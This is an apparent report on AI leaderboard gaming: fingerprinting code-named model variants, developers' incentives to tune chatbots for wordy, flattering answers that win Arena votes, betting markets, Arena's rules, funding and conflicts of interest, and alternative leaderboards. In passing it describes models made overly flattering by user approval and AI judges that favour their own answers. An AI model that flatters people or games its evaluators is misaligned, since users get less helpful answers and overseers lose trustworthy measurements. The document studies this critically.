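This problem could also affect a test of a leaderboard entry. Two versions of one model that differ only in post-training are also closely related, and the tuned version would write every answer instead of a tenth of them. Adjusting the temperature could then hide part of the difference the tester is looking for.

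### Fingerprints in ordinary text

A text fingerprint is a set of writing patterns that identifies the model behind an answer. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 799 prompts and trained a simple classifier on their structure, grammar, vocabulary and meaning. Given a single answer from one of eight models, including the public Llama 4 Maverick, the classifier identified the right model 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

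Formatting accounted for some of this accuracy, but much of it came from other features of the text. After Modarres and colleagues cut words from the beginning and end of each answer and removed the formatting, capitals and punctuation, accuracy was still 67%. When they first had another model paraphrase the answers, accuracy fell to 56%. A developer that removed bold text and emoji from a variant's answers would still leave plenty of other evidence.

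Related models are harder to tell apart. The classifier distinguished Maverick from Llama 3.3 70B in 68% of cases, where guessing would get 50%. One answer is therefore weak evidence, but if the errors were independent, a majority vote over 25 answers would be right about 97% of the time.

Very similar variants may still be impossible to tell apart. Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on maths problems and varied the strength of the change. The stronger the change, the more easily the classifier distinguished a model from the original, but it could barely separate Llama models tuned at neighbouring strengths. A developer testing a dozen variants on Arena might have several this similar.

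Accuracy also depends on the kind of prompt. On one set of prompts, it was 95% for arguments and advice but 36% for rewriting, where the user's text determines most of the answer. The classifier can only choose from the models on its list, so it would assign an unreleased variant to the known model that the variant most resembled.

Post-training leaves some traces that a reader can count. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, had twelve models write essays and counted the em dashes. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, and Meta's Llama models used none. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used about 0.5, so Meta's post-training seems to have removed them, but that comparison rests on only ten samples from the base model.

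A punctuation rate can't identify an author by itself. Freeburg's eight human-written essays ranged from 0.3 to 17 em dashes per 1,000 words, and a developer can change how often a model uses them. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) recommends treating text fingerprints as probabilistic evidence, because prompts and settings affect them.

### Putting a developer's name to a code name

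When a model is still in private testing, outsiders have no endpoint to query and no public version to compare it with. They can only meet it by chance in battles and ask it who made it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* used this method to link 27 code-named entries to Meta.

A model's own statement about who made it may be unreliable, because a system prompt can tell the model to hide its maker. Fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its answers, would avoid that problem. In simulations by Miao and colleagues, 25 short answers were enough to pick the right model from 15 candidates 98% of the time. However, an unreleased variant would not be among the candidates, so fingerprinting could at best link it to the developer's earlier models by resemblance.

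Correctly linking a code-named model to its developer doesn't show which variant the developer later released. To find out, someone has to save the code-named model's answers and compare them with the released model's.

### What detection cannot settle

All these methods examine a model's behaviour, which is poor evidence of why a developer built it. The matched prompts show that the experimental Maverick was wordier and more flattering than the public one, but they would have given the same result if Meta had built it for its own assistant and later decided to enter it on Arena. Developers often make variants for particular products or customers, and these would also fail an identity test.

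Evidence of why a model was tuned has to come from the people involved or from their records, such as Zuckerberg's remark about tuning a version to reach the top of a leaderboard, or xAI's account of how it trained Grok 4.1.

Investigators could not compare separate ranked and released versions of Grok 4.1, because xAI presented them as the same model. They could compare it with Grok 4, but a new model differs from its predecessor for many reasons besides tuning for voters or judges.

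If Meta had released the experimental version as Llama 4 Maverick, comparing the ranked and public models would have shown no difference. The public model would have been just as wordy and flattering, and its score would have been accurate.

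## Why developers want a high arena rank

Developers rarely explain why they tuned a model, but the benefits of a high arena rank are easier to document. Companies can advertise a high rank, and reporters write about it. People also bet millions of dollars a month on which company will rank first.

### Launch posts, investors and staff

An arena result works well in a launch announcement because readers can compare it with a rival's without knowing anything about benchmarks. OpenAI cited one for GPT-4o mini in July 2024, as did Meta for Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and xAI for Grok 4.1 in November 2025.

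The lead can change hands quickly. ChatGPT held first place for one day in November 2024, between two Gemini models. A year later, xAI announced that Grok 4.1 was first with 1,483 points, and Google's Gemini 3 passed it later that month with 1,501. The 18-point difference implies that voters would choose Gemini in about 53% of battles. Invezz (2025), a financial news site, called the score "historic" because no model had reached 1,500 before.

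Invezz linked that score to the "code red" that Sam Altman declared at OpenAI in early December 2025. Altman wanted the company to pause side projects, such as its Sora video generator, for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes this as putting mass popularity ahead of more ambitious research.

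Altman also wrote in the memo that OpenAI should be "at the top of things like LM [A]rena", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which reports that OpenAI's staff were following the leaderboard closely. Seven months earlier, the company had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o that users' approval had made too flattering. The memo shows that Altman wanted a high rank, but not that he wanted to get it through style, since a more capable model would also rise.

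OpenAI had financial reasons to worry about seeming to fall behind. Fortune (2025) reported that it was counting on raising another $100 billion and needed more subscription revenue to satisfy investors. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) cites a former OpenAI researcher as saying that if Google overtook OpenAI "in raw performance", it would basically kill OpenAI's business of selling models to developers. However, that fear is about performance, and rank is only one sign of performance. The article attributes OpenAI's code red to Gemini 3's quality and growing use, without mentioning Arena.

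*The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that benchmarks influence funding decisions, which is plausible but hard to show for any particular investment. Arena's influence on the press is easier to see. The paper cites a Wall Street Journal article that describes Arena as the AI industry's "obsession" and a Bloomberg article about how Arena had announced the arrival of the Chinese company DeepSeek before it became famous. Little-known developers probably gain the most from this attention, since reporters already cover Google's and OpenAI's releases.

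### Nano-banana

In August 2025 Google got several weeks of publicity for an image model it had not yet announced. The team had settled on the technical name Gemini 2.5 Flash Image but still needed a code name for Arena, according to Google's own account, *How Nano Banana got its name* (Marini, 2026). The product manager Naina Raisinghani combined two of her nicknames and suggested "Nano Banana".

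The model appeared on Arena in early August. Users liked its name and were impressed that it could edit a photo without changing how the person in it looked. People began guessing who had made it. Particle.news' *Mystery ‘Nano-Banana’ Image Model Wows Testers as Google Guesses Intensify* reports that Google did not answer reporters' questions, while Raisinghani and another Google employee, Logan Kilpatrick, posted banana-themed messages. Arena hides models' names to keep the voting fair, but here the secrecy also worked as a teaser campaign.

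Before Nano Banana's release, people who wanted to try it had to keep entering battles until the platform happened to pick it. LMArena's *What is Nano Banana?* credits the model with bringing in more than 5 million votes, over 2.5 million of them in battles that included it. The platform had collected only a little more than 3 million votes in its first two years. The model also led the runner-up by 171 points, the largest lead in the platform's history, which implies that it would win about 73% of battles between the two.

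Google's reputation improved too. In the newsletter issue *31 August 2025*, the analyst Benedict Evans recalled that people once thought Google couldn't do AI, and wrote that nobody that week was comparing its chief executive to Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft when it fell behind in smartphones. The AI adviser Allie K. Miller told Kahn and colleagues that when Mark Cuban said "Nano Banana" at an event, an audience of thousands, most of them new to AI, nodded in recognition.

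How much of this came from Arena is unclear. Google's Gemini app grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million by Alphabet's third-quarter report, but most of that period came after the public release. The code name helped the model early on, but people also had to like using it. Raisinghani credits its success partly to its release in every country on the first day, and partly to trends such as turning photos into toy figurines, which started in Thailand.

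### Betting on first place

Since at least 2025, people have also been able to bet on the leaderboard on Kalshi and Polymarket, prediction markets where traders buy and sell contracts on future events. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents suggests that traders think the event has about a 60% chance of happening.

DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) reports that both exchanges use Arena's text leaderboard with style control removed for the contracts that end on 31 December 2026.

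| Rule | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| What the trader picks | A named model | A company |
| When the exchange checks the board | 10 a.m. Eastern time | Noon Eastern time |
| First tiebreaker | Higher Arena score | Higher Arena score, unrounded if necessary |
| Next tiebreaker | More votes, then earlier release | Alphabetical order of the companies |

A trader can therefore be right about the company and still lose on Kalshi by picking the wrong model. In July, September and October 2026, none of the models Kalshi had listed came first, so every contract that named a model paid nothing.

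DeFi Rate's figures add up to about $202 million in trades on Polymarket's monthly contracts and about $12 million on Kalshi's from August 2025 to October 2026. These totals overstate the money at risk, because traders can buy and sell repeatedly and the Kalshi figures count each contract at its full $1 value. Polymarket's volume peaked at $36 million in December 2025, the month of OpenAI's code red, and had fallen to about $4 million by October 2026.

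Google won on Polymarket every month from August 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic won every month from February to September, and Google won again in October. Traders did not expect Anthropic's run. The Deep View's *Prediction markets favor Google over OpenAI* reported during the code red that Polymarket gave Google a 74% chance of leading at the end of March and a 65% chance at the end of June.

Arena's default ranking includes style control. With it removed, a model that climbs by writing long, formatted answers can win the bet without being first on the page visitors normally see. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* reproduces a second Polymarket contract for December 2025, which used the default ranking instead.

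In *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses*, Raab (2025) describes how day trader Foster McCoy bet $4,500 on Google's Gemini and made $10,000 within hours, after noticing that people were misreading a ranking site that seemed to favour OpenAI's new GPT-5. People could easily make this kind of mistake by confusing Arena's rankings with and without style control.

The contracts could also reward people with inside information, such as a developer's employees who know how a private variant is scoring. Bets on release dates have already raised a related suspicion. Drew reports in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that several accounts bet on OpenAI releasing a new model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them. This doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI was involved, and the bets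 did not depend on Arena.

Betting on leaderboard rankings gives developers publicity, though they don't receive the winnings. Polymarket's question for November 2026 was "Which company has the best AI model end of November?", which makes the company leading one leaderboard sound like the one with the best AI overall.

### A small model of the incentive

Suppose two developers have equally capable models and are competing for 100 buyers. Before release, each can tune its model either for votes, which gives it a higher rank, or for use, which makes it more helpful to buyers. If both make the same choice, they get 50 buyers each. If they choose differently and buyers see only the rank, all 100 buy the model tuned for votes.

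| | B tunes for votes | B tunes for use |
|---|---|---|
| **A tunes for votes** | 50 buyers each | A gets 100, B gets 0 |
| **A tunes for use** | A gets 0, B gets 100 | 50 buyers each |

If developer B tunes for votes, developer A gets 50 buyers by also tuning for votes and none by tuning for use. If B tunes for use, A gets 100 buyers by tuning for votes and 50 by tuning for use. So A should tune for votes whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Each ends up with 50 buyers, the same as if both had tuned for use, but the buyers get less helpful models.

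This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *The Leaderboard Illusion* applies the law to Arena. Neither developer has to be dishonest for this to happen. Each may know that the other's choice is bad for buyers and still be unable to risk a different one.

The result changes if some buyers ignore the rank. Let s be the share who follow it, and suppose the rest try both models and buy the more helpful one. Tuning for votes may also carry a risk. If p is the chance that people find out and L is the number of buyers the developer would then lose, tuning for votes pays when

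```
100 × s - p × L > 50
```

The condition is the same whichever choice the other developer makes. If 80% of buyers follow the rank and there is no risk, the left side is 80 and tuning for votes is the better choice. Adding a 25% chance of losing 40 buyers lowers it to 70, which is still above 50. The chance of being caught would have to exceed 75% to change the decision. If fewer than half of buyers follow the rank, tuning for use is better even with no risk of being caught.

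Business customers probably test models more than ordinary users do, because they spend more and have specific tasks in mind. Kahn and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic had 40% of the enterprise market in late 2025 and Google had 21%, although Google had been leading Arena for months. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and OpenAI disputes the figures. If they are roughly right, many businesses were not simply buying the top-ranked model.

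The risk of embarrassment restrains developers less than Meta's experience with Maverick suggests. If a developer releases the same tuned model it tested, the chance of exposure is close to zero because there is no mismatch to find.

Buyers may also use other leaderboards instead of Arena. If half of the 80 buyers who follow a rank switched to a leaderboard where the more helpful model came first, only 40 would still choose the model tuned for votes.

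Different leaderboards can put different models first. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a Kalshi contract that pays out based on coding scores from LiveBench, a benchmark whose questions are regularly rewritten so that models can't memorise the answers. In late August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led that board with 85.99, OpenAI had four of the top six places, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was 16th with 78.89. Anthropic also won the August contracts on Arena's text board, but with a different model, Claude Opus 5.

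More leaderboards don't always help buyers, because a developer can advertise whichever one its model did best on. A buyer who sees only that result has nothing to check it against.

The model exaggerates the conflict by making developers choose one kind of tuning. In practice, a clearer answer may both win votes and be more useful. The model also assumes equal capability, which is most realistic near the top of the board. On 24 November 2026 the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, was 11 points ahead of second place, enough to win about 52% of battles. A small change in style could reverse that gap but would do little for a model 200 points behind.

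### Developers who play the board down

Mark Zuckerberg and Cohere's Nick Frosst have both downplayed the importance of Arena rankings, and both had an interest in doing so. Frosst doubts Arena's value to businesses, which are Cohere's customers, but his doubt is reasonable because the site's visitors are anonymous and ask whatever they like. Zuckerberg criticised tuning for leaderboards when the released version of Meta's Maverick model ranked 35th.

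Meta later climbed to sixth place with Muse Spark 1.1, which may have been because it had built a better model or because it still cared what voters liked.

OpenAI has had less success since Altman set the goal of being at the top. Either Google or Anthropic held first place on Polymarket's version of the ranking at every month-end check from December 2025 to October 2026.

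## Arena's rules, customers and investors

OpenAI, Google and xAI compete for first place on Arena, and The Information reports that all three are customers of the company that runs it. Arena began as a university project that ranked models for free. Since September 2025 it has sold evaluations to the developers it ranks.

### The rules from 2024 to 2026

Arena first published a policy on unreleased models on 1 March 2024. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* is that page as it stood in mid-2025, after the company had edited it. A developer could enter a model under an anonymous label, and the model stayed until its rating settled or the developer withdrew it. Arena would then "share the result privately with the model provider", along with a sample of up to 20% of the votes. Only models that the public could download, reach through an API or use in a product such as ChatGPT could appear on the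 leaderboard.

Arena's policy did not explicitly require the version people voted on to be the version they could use, and Meta and Arena interpreted it differently when Meta entered the experimental Maverick. In a statement that Willison (2025) reposted on 8 April, Arena promised to update its policies "so this confusion doesn't occur in the future".

Several changes followed within three months. In May, Arena made style control the default view. It began keeping a public list of retired models on 15 June and promised to release "100% of the arena vote data used for the public leaderboard" from 1 July. In response to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, it also changed the policy to state that every developer may test multiple variants. But the edited page still did not require the tested and released models to match.

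Under the 30 April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer that wants a score listed at launch "must confirm in writing that the pre-release model is identical" to the one it intends to release. It must also publicly commit to releasing the model within two weeks and give Arena access for at least 30 days. If the two models differ, Arena removes the entry.

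The clause closes the gap that Maverick exposed, but it relies on the developer's word. The policy describes no Arena test comparing the two models, although the endpoint test by Miao and colleagues costs less than 5 cents.

The April 2026 policy also let the developer of a public model "choose a system prompt for configuration", so voters could have been judging a different assistant from the one API customers got by default. Arena's current rules, which are undated but seem to be later, omit that sentence.

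The current rules also limit the leaderboard to models offered by the companies that made them. In 2025, Arena accepted third-party services provided it labelled them. In August 2026, according to its changelog, Arena corrected two image models' scores by replacing those from an outside host, fal.ai, with scores from the models' native endpoints.

Arena earlier pledged to release every vote behind the leaderboard, but in both 2026 versions of its policy it promises only "a fraction of the data". It may still release all the votes.

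### What happened to the critics' recommendations

Of the five recommendations in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Arena has fully adopted only the list of retired models.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every tested variant's score, with no option to withdraw | Only the developer receives an unreleased variant's score, and it may withdraw the variant | Refused, but Arena labels some scores preliminary |
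| Limit how many variants a company can test at once | Developers may test several, within the site's capacity | Refused |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire models that are unavailable, superseded or worse than cheaper rivals | Not adopted |
| Publish a full list of retired models | Arena keeps a public list | Adopted |
| Choose the pairs for which another vote would reduce uncertainty most | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments | Not adopted |

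Arena's refusal to publish every variant's score matters most. In a 2025 introduction to the site, LMArena says it publishes scores only for public models so that people can try those models and check the results. This is a fair reason not to rank a model nobody can use, but it doesn't explain why Arena couldn't at least state how many variants were tested, as Willison had suggested. The omission matters because private tests are common. LMArena had run more than 300 by April 2025.

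Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, the developer can't stop the test, and Arena publishes the score.

The 2026 rules apply the preliminary label more broadly, to any model whose votes came from private testing, no matter how few variants the developer tested. They are less precise about how many new votes are required, replacing 2,000 with "enough fresh votes".

Arena has also lowered the minimum number of votes for a first score from 2,000 to 1,000, although it typically collects more. With 1,000 votes each, the best of ten identical variants would score about 17 points too high, compared with 12 at the old minimum.

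Arena's rules still allow a lot of private testing. At least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so unreleased models could appear in as many as 80%.

### From Berkeley to a $3.1 billion company

Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang were PhD students at UC Berkeley when they launched the site in 2023. They worked with Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who had co-founded the data company Databricks. According to Zhang's *LMArena*, a profile published by the investment firm Contrary, the project ran on volunteers, academic funding and sponsorship.

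One sponsor became a major investor. Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision* reports that Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, set up a legal entity for the project and gave it grants before the founders committed to starting a company.

Arena's founders announced the company, Arena Intelligence Inc., on 17 April 2025, nine days after Arena's statement about Maverick. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that they wanted money to improve the platform and promised to keep it neutral. LMArena said it hadn't "fully worked out the business model", but it expected AI companies to want neutral evaluations that would help them develop models faster.

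The company has since raised $450 million in less than a year and a half.

| Announced | Amount | Valuation | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | Andreessen Horowitz and UC Investments |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | Felicis and UC Investments |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures |

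LMArena confirmed the amount of the first round, and Zhang gives the valuation. UC Investments manages money for the University of California, so the university where the project began has a financial interest in it. Kleiner Perkins, Laude Ventures and The House Fund invested in the first two rounds. *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), an announcement by the company's law firm, Cooley, names LDVP as another investor in the second. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) names Salesforce Ventures, 01 Advisors, Dell Technologies Capital and Endeavor Catalyst among the investors in the third, along with existing investors AMP PBC and QuantumLight.

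None of these lists includes OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta or xAI, so they don't support the claim that the companies competing at the top of the leaderboard own shares in Arena. Those companies could still be investors, because LMArena's list for the first round ends with "and others". Some investors have an indirect interest in the ranking. Khosla Ventures was an early backer of OpenAI, and Lightspeed has invested in Anthropic.

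Arena launched its first paid product, AI Evaluations, on 16 September 2025, according to LMArena's blog. Its annualised revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, was $30 million by December and reached $100 million in June 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, Arena's chief executive acknowledges that this income depends on how much customers use the service and is not recurring. Arena could therefore earn much less if model launches slowed for a few months.

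The Information names OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among Arena's customers but doesn't report how much each one pays. Zhang also lists Anthropic and Meta as main customers, but counts their use of the public leaderboard, so neither necessarily buys evaluations. Sacra, which researches private companies, infers from Arena's rapid growth that most of the early revenue came from a few large developers and businesses.

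### What a paying developer gets

According to LMArena's launch post, customers of AI Evaluations get a detailed analysis of how Arena's users rated their model, representative samples of the users' feedback, and an agreed delivery date. Sacra reports that the price depends on the number of battles, votes and prompts, and that developers can use the service to test unreleased versions of their models.

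This could help a developer tune a model for voters. LMArena says in its introduction to the site that developers learn from tests "which phrasing sounds more helpful" and "what tone feels more human". It considers it "a positive thing" when testing and data help models optimise for people's preferences.

According to the same introduction, developers can't plan for the evaluation, however many variants they test, because about 70% of each month's prompts are new. New prompts prevent a model from memorising answers, but developers can still learn that voters like longer or more cheerful answers, and a model can use that style whatever the question.

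More votes make it easier to tell whether a change in style raised a model's score. Suppose a developer tests two variants whose true scores differ by 20 Arena points. With 1,000 votes each, the standard error of the gap is about 16 points, so the measured gap could easily be luck. With 10,000 votes each, the standard error falls to about 5 points, and the developer can be fairly confident which variant voters prefer.

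The feedback samples could also show why they prefer it. A developer with the answers and votes can run the same kind of regression as style control. For evenly matched models and a style feature measured in standard deviations, the error in the feature's coefficient is roughly

```
standard error ≈ 2 / √n
```

where n is the number of votes in the sample. Arena's coefficient for length was 0.238 in April 2025. Under the old policy, a test with 1,000 votes gave the developer a sample of at most 200, for a standard error of 0.14, which is too large to measure the effect of length reliably. A sample of 2,000 votes reduces it to about 0.045 and makes the effect obvious. Detecting the much smaller effect of a very positive tone, 0.029, would take about 19,000 votes.

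A developer could also use this feedback to find questions that its model answers badly, and Arena's description of the product doesn't favour style over substance. But this use is hard to separate from tuning a model to please voters, because a vote for a longer answer doesn't show whether the extra text helped.

Paid testing may also widen the gap between rich and poor developers. LMArena had defended private testing as open to every developer, but if developers can now pay for larger tests, those with bigger budgets can collect more votes. LMArena has promised "flexible pricing" for open-weight models and nonprofits, which should reduce this advantage but may not remove it.

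### The conflict of interest

Zhang argues that Arena's easiest way to profit is to sell evaluation tools, data and other services to "the same labs whose models it ranks", and that this could push it to favour large customers. Sacra warns of the same tension and adds that even perceived favouritism could damage the business.

Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict. They judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrowers usually pay for the ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave their highest ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. Banks could take their business to another agency if they didn't like a rating. They could also find out how an agency would rate a planned security and adjust it until it barely qualified for the grade they wanted.

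That last practice is the closest parallel to Arena. A developer can privately test a model, learn what voters think of it, change it and test it again before the public sees a score. The agency in this comparison sells information that helps its customers earn a higher rating, while buyers see only the final result, and it doesn't need to falsify anything to do this.

Arena also earns more when developers run more tests. The critics' proposed limit of three variants per company would now probably reduce its revenue, and so would publishing every score if that made developers reluctant to test. Arena rejected both ideas before it had a paid product, so revenue from testing can't have been the original reason, but it does give Arena a reason not to reconsider. Investors also expect a lot of growth. In October 2026 they valued the company at about 31 times its June annualised revenue.

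Arena's first response is that voters decide which model wins. They choose between anonymous answers, so an employee can't simply give a customer a better score, as an analyst at a rating agency could. Angelopoulos told Latent Space that the public leaderboard is "a charity" and that developers can't pay to get on or off it. Coordinated voters could still try to rig the results. Arena's defences include discarding votes cast after a model's identity is known, and its older policy described plans for statistical checks and optional user accounts.

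Although voting is anonymous, Arena still decides how often each model appears, which models to retire, when a score has enough votes and which features of style to correct for. Any of these choices could help one developer more than another, even unintentionally. In its defence, the company promises to evaluate all public models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest", and it has publicly logged changes to that method since July 2025. An unexplained change that helped a customer would therefore be risky for Arena, but outsiders would still find it hard to tell a biased choice from an ordinary one.

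Open code and data provide another check, and Arena says that "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data". With a full set of votes, outsiders could reproduce the scores, but with a partial set they can only check whether the scores look plausible. Even the full set wouldn't let them check whether Arena sampled models fairly in private tests or whether a developer gave Arena the same model that it released.

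Arena also argues that favouritism would be bad for business. When it became a company, it called neutrality and community trust "essential to the success of our business". Midha (2025) similarly argues in *Investing in LMArena* that no business will stake its future on AI systems that only their creators have evaluated. An obviously rigged leaderboard would be of little use to businesses choosing a model, or to developers who want to advertise their rank.

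Arena depends on its reputation, which is a good reason to expect it to avoid crude favouritism but is less reassuring about small advantages that outsiders would struggle to detect. Credit-rating agencies also depended on their reputations, and that did not prevent their failures before 2008. However, Arena has more competition than the agencies had, so buyers can more easily check its rankings against other public tests.

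The results so far do not suggest that customers can buy first place. Anthropic, which The Information did not name as a customer, won most of Polymarket's monthly contracts in 2026, while OpenAI, which it did name, won none through October. This is weak evidence, because The Information gave only examples of customers and Anthropic may also be paying. Nor does it rule out a small advantage for customers lower on the leaderboard.

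Others besides Cohere's researchers have a stake in the argument about Arena. Sacra points out that Surge AI competes with Arena for developers' evaluation budgets. Midha's firm was about to profit from Arena's growth when he praised its reliability. Contrary, which published Zhang's warning, discloses that its clients may invest for or against the companies it covers.

Arena now wants to judge more than which answers people like. When it announced its latest funding, it said the world needed a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use and behaves as people expect, according to the Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026). If buyers and governments come to rely on those judgements, a bad result could hurt one of Arena's customers far more than losing a few places on a chatbot leaderboard would.

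## Leaderboards built to resist tuning for style

Style control adjusts the scores after people have voted. Several newer leaderboards instead change the data they collect. They gather votes from different people, have voters compare finished work, or record what an AI agent does instead of asking people whether they like it. Fradkin and colleagues have also estimated what users would gain if each had their own ranking.

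### Different voters and harder questions

The data company Scale AI launched the SEAL Showdown leaderboard in September 2025. Its voters are people already using Scale's chat application for their own purposes. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the application occasionally asks users to compare an answer from the model they have been talking to with one from another model. Users can decline, but only before they see the answers. The models' names stay hidden until the vote. The conversation then continues from the winning answer, so voters have some reason to pick the one that helps them.

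Scale verifies its users and allows each person one account. About 60% of users took part in three comparisons or fewer, so a few enthusiasts are unlikely to dominate the ranking. The users' median age is 31 and 89% have a college education, so they are not a cross-section of the public.

These voters liked long answers too. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Showdown therefore corrects for length and formatting, as Arena does, and also for how long each answer took to load. Voters favoured the slower answer, and Scale suspects they took the wait as a sign of careful thought.

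| Model | Uncorrected rank | Loading time corrected | Length corrected | Formatting corrected | All three corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Google led Arena's text board that month, judging by Polymarket's payouts. Gemini 2.5 Pro also led Showdown before any correction, but the corrections, mainly the one for length, moved it to fourth. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text, and correcting for formatting alone lifted it four places, but the other two corrections cancelled the gain.

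The correction for loading time is debatable. Some models are slow because they reason before answering, and if the reasoning improves the answer, the correction removes credit for that improvement. Scale compared versions of Claude with and without extended reasoning and found that the reasoning helped on difficult prompts, which were too rare on Showdown to affect the ranking much.

Scale also has a conflict of interest, because a deal had taken its head, Alexandr Wang, to Meta three months before the launch. But Meta's only model in the first ranking, the public Llama 4 Maverick, tied for last place with OpenAI's o4-mini, 113 points behind GPT-5 Chat.

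Scale promises not to give outsiders the votes behind the ranking and to wait at least 60 days before sharing similar data with them. This makes it harder for developers to train on the test data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the scores. The delay offers little protection against tuning for style, because voters' taste for length changes slowly and a developer could learn it from old data.

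Showdown's policies address some of the complaints in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Scale gives 30 days' notice before removing a model and favours pairs of models for which another vote would most reduce uncertainty. It lists only publicly available models, but its published policy does not mention private testing.

Arena's December 2025 analysis, Arena Expert, compares how models perform on expert and general prompts, and Arena recommends it for telling leading models apart. Harder prompts alone do not remove the influence of style, since GPT-4o mini fell on Arena's hard prompts once style was controlled for. Experts are only a partial remedy, because those in the MultiPref data also favoured longer answers.

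### Checklists and finished work

Leaderboards can also give the judge something more specific to assess. WildBench, a 2024 benchmark built from real users' requests, gives its AI judge a checklist for each task. For a request to plan a trip on a budget, the checklist might include whether the costs add up. WildBench can also count a narrow win as a tie when the winning answer is much longer.

A checklist directs the judge's attention to content, but the judge still has to decide whether an answer meets each item, and AI judges often miss errors. Arena also reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. A developer could train a model to write answers that appear to meet every item likely to be on the checklist.

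On other boards, people compare what the models have made. Arena's users vote on working web pages, and since November 2026 on 3D creations. A user can click a button on a web page and see that it doesn't work, which is easier than checking a paragraph for factual errors. After analysing more than 250,000 coding prompts, Arena split its web development board into categories because the overall ranking hid differences between models. *Computer Agent Arena* describes an open-source platform where people compare agents that operate a computer.

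But finished work has a style too, and *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed evidence of this from a voting site for data science. A user uploads data with a question and chooses a model, and the site adds a second one. Each model writes and runs code, then produces a full report. The user compares the two analyses without knowing which model made which, then votes and can tick reasons for the vote.

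Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. Claude Opus 5 came first, 133 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies that it would win about 68% of comparisons between the two. Where users gave a reason for their vote, they cited completeness 61% of the time, accuracy 49% and better charts 32%. When Sun and colleagues ranked the models using only the votes where users cited accuracy, GPT-5.6 Sol came first. Claude Opus 5 led on completeness and charts.

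They also tested which measurable features were associated with winning, using a regression that, like style control's, accounts for each model's strength. The odds ratio is the factor by which a one-standard-deviation lead in a feature multiplies the odds of winning when the other features are equal.

| Feature | Odds ratio | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| More figures | 1.68 | 1.36 to 2.14 |
| Longer running time | 1.59 | 1.29 to 1.99 |
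| More tables | 1.58 | 1.34 to 1.91 |
| More files | 1.24 | 1.01 to 1.57 |
| More words | 0.81 | 0.52 to 1.26 |
| More pages | 0.73 | 0.45 to 1.14 |

Between equally strong models, an odds ratio of 1.68 means that the one with the lead in figures wins 63% of the time. In Arena's chats, the same relative lead in length meant winning 56% of the time. Extra text did little for these reports when the other features were equal, while extra figures helped more than extra length does in chat. Figures can be useful content, and the regression can't separate a helpful chart from a decorative one. DSArena's ranking does not correct for text length or figures.

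In 37 of 500 sampled comparisons, three AI judges agreed that the report with better figures was less correct. Users chose the more correct report in only 40.5% of these cases, while the judges chose it in 68 to 78%. In one case, a user preferred the report with stronger charts, but two of the judges explained that the other report handled incomplete survival data properly and did not treat a non-significant result as proof that two groups were the same.

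This result rests on only 37 cases, so the users' true rate could be anywhere from about 25 to 57%. The AI judges also decided which report was more correct, so their votes were likely to match that label more often. Still, there is no sign that the users checked the statistics closely, and a developer could probably climb this leaderboard by adding charts.

### Recording what agents do

In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that does not use pairwise votes. On Agent Arena, people give an AI agent real work, such as writing code or preparing a document, and the platform randomly assigns the model that runs it. Arena originally scored each model on five signals:

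- **Confirmed success:** whether the user's last click on an approve or disapprove button for a task was an approval.
- **Praise and complaint:** whether the user's messages contained more explicit praise than explicit complaints.
- **Steerability:** whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it.
- **Bash recovery:** how many further commands the agent needed after making an error in the command line, with a penalty for giving up.
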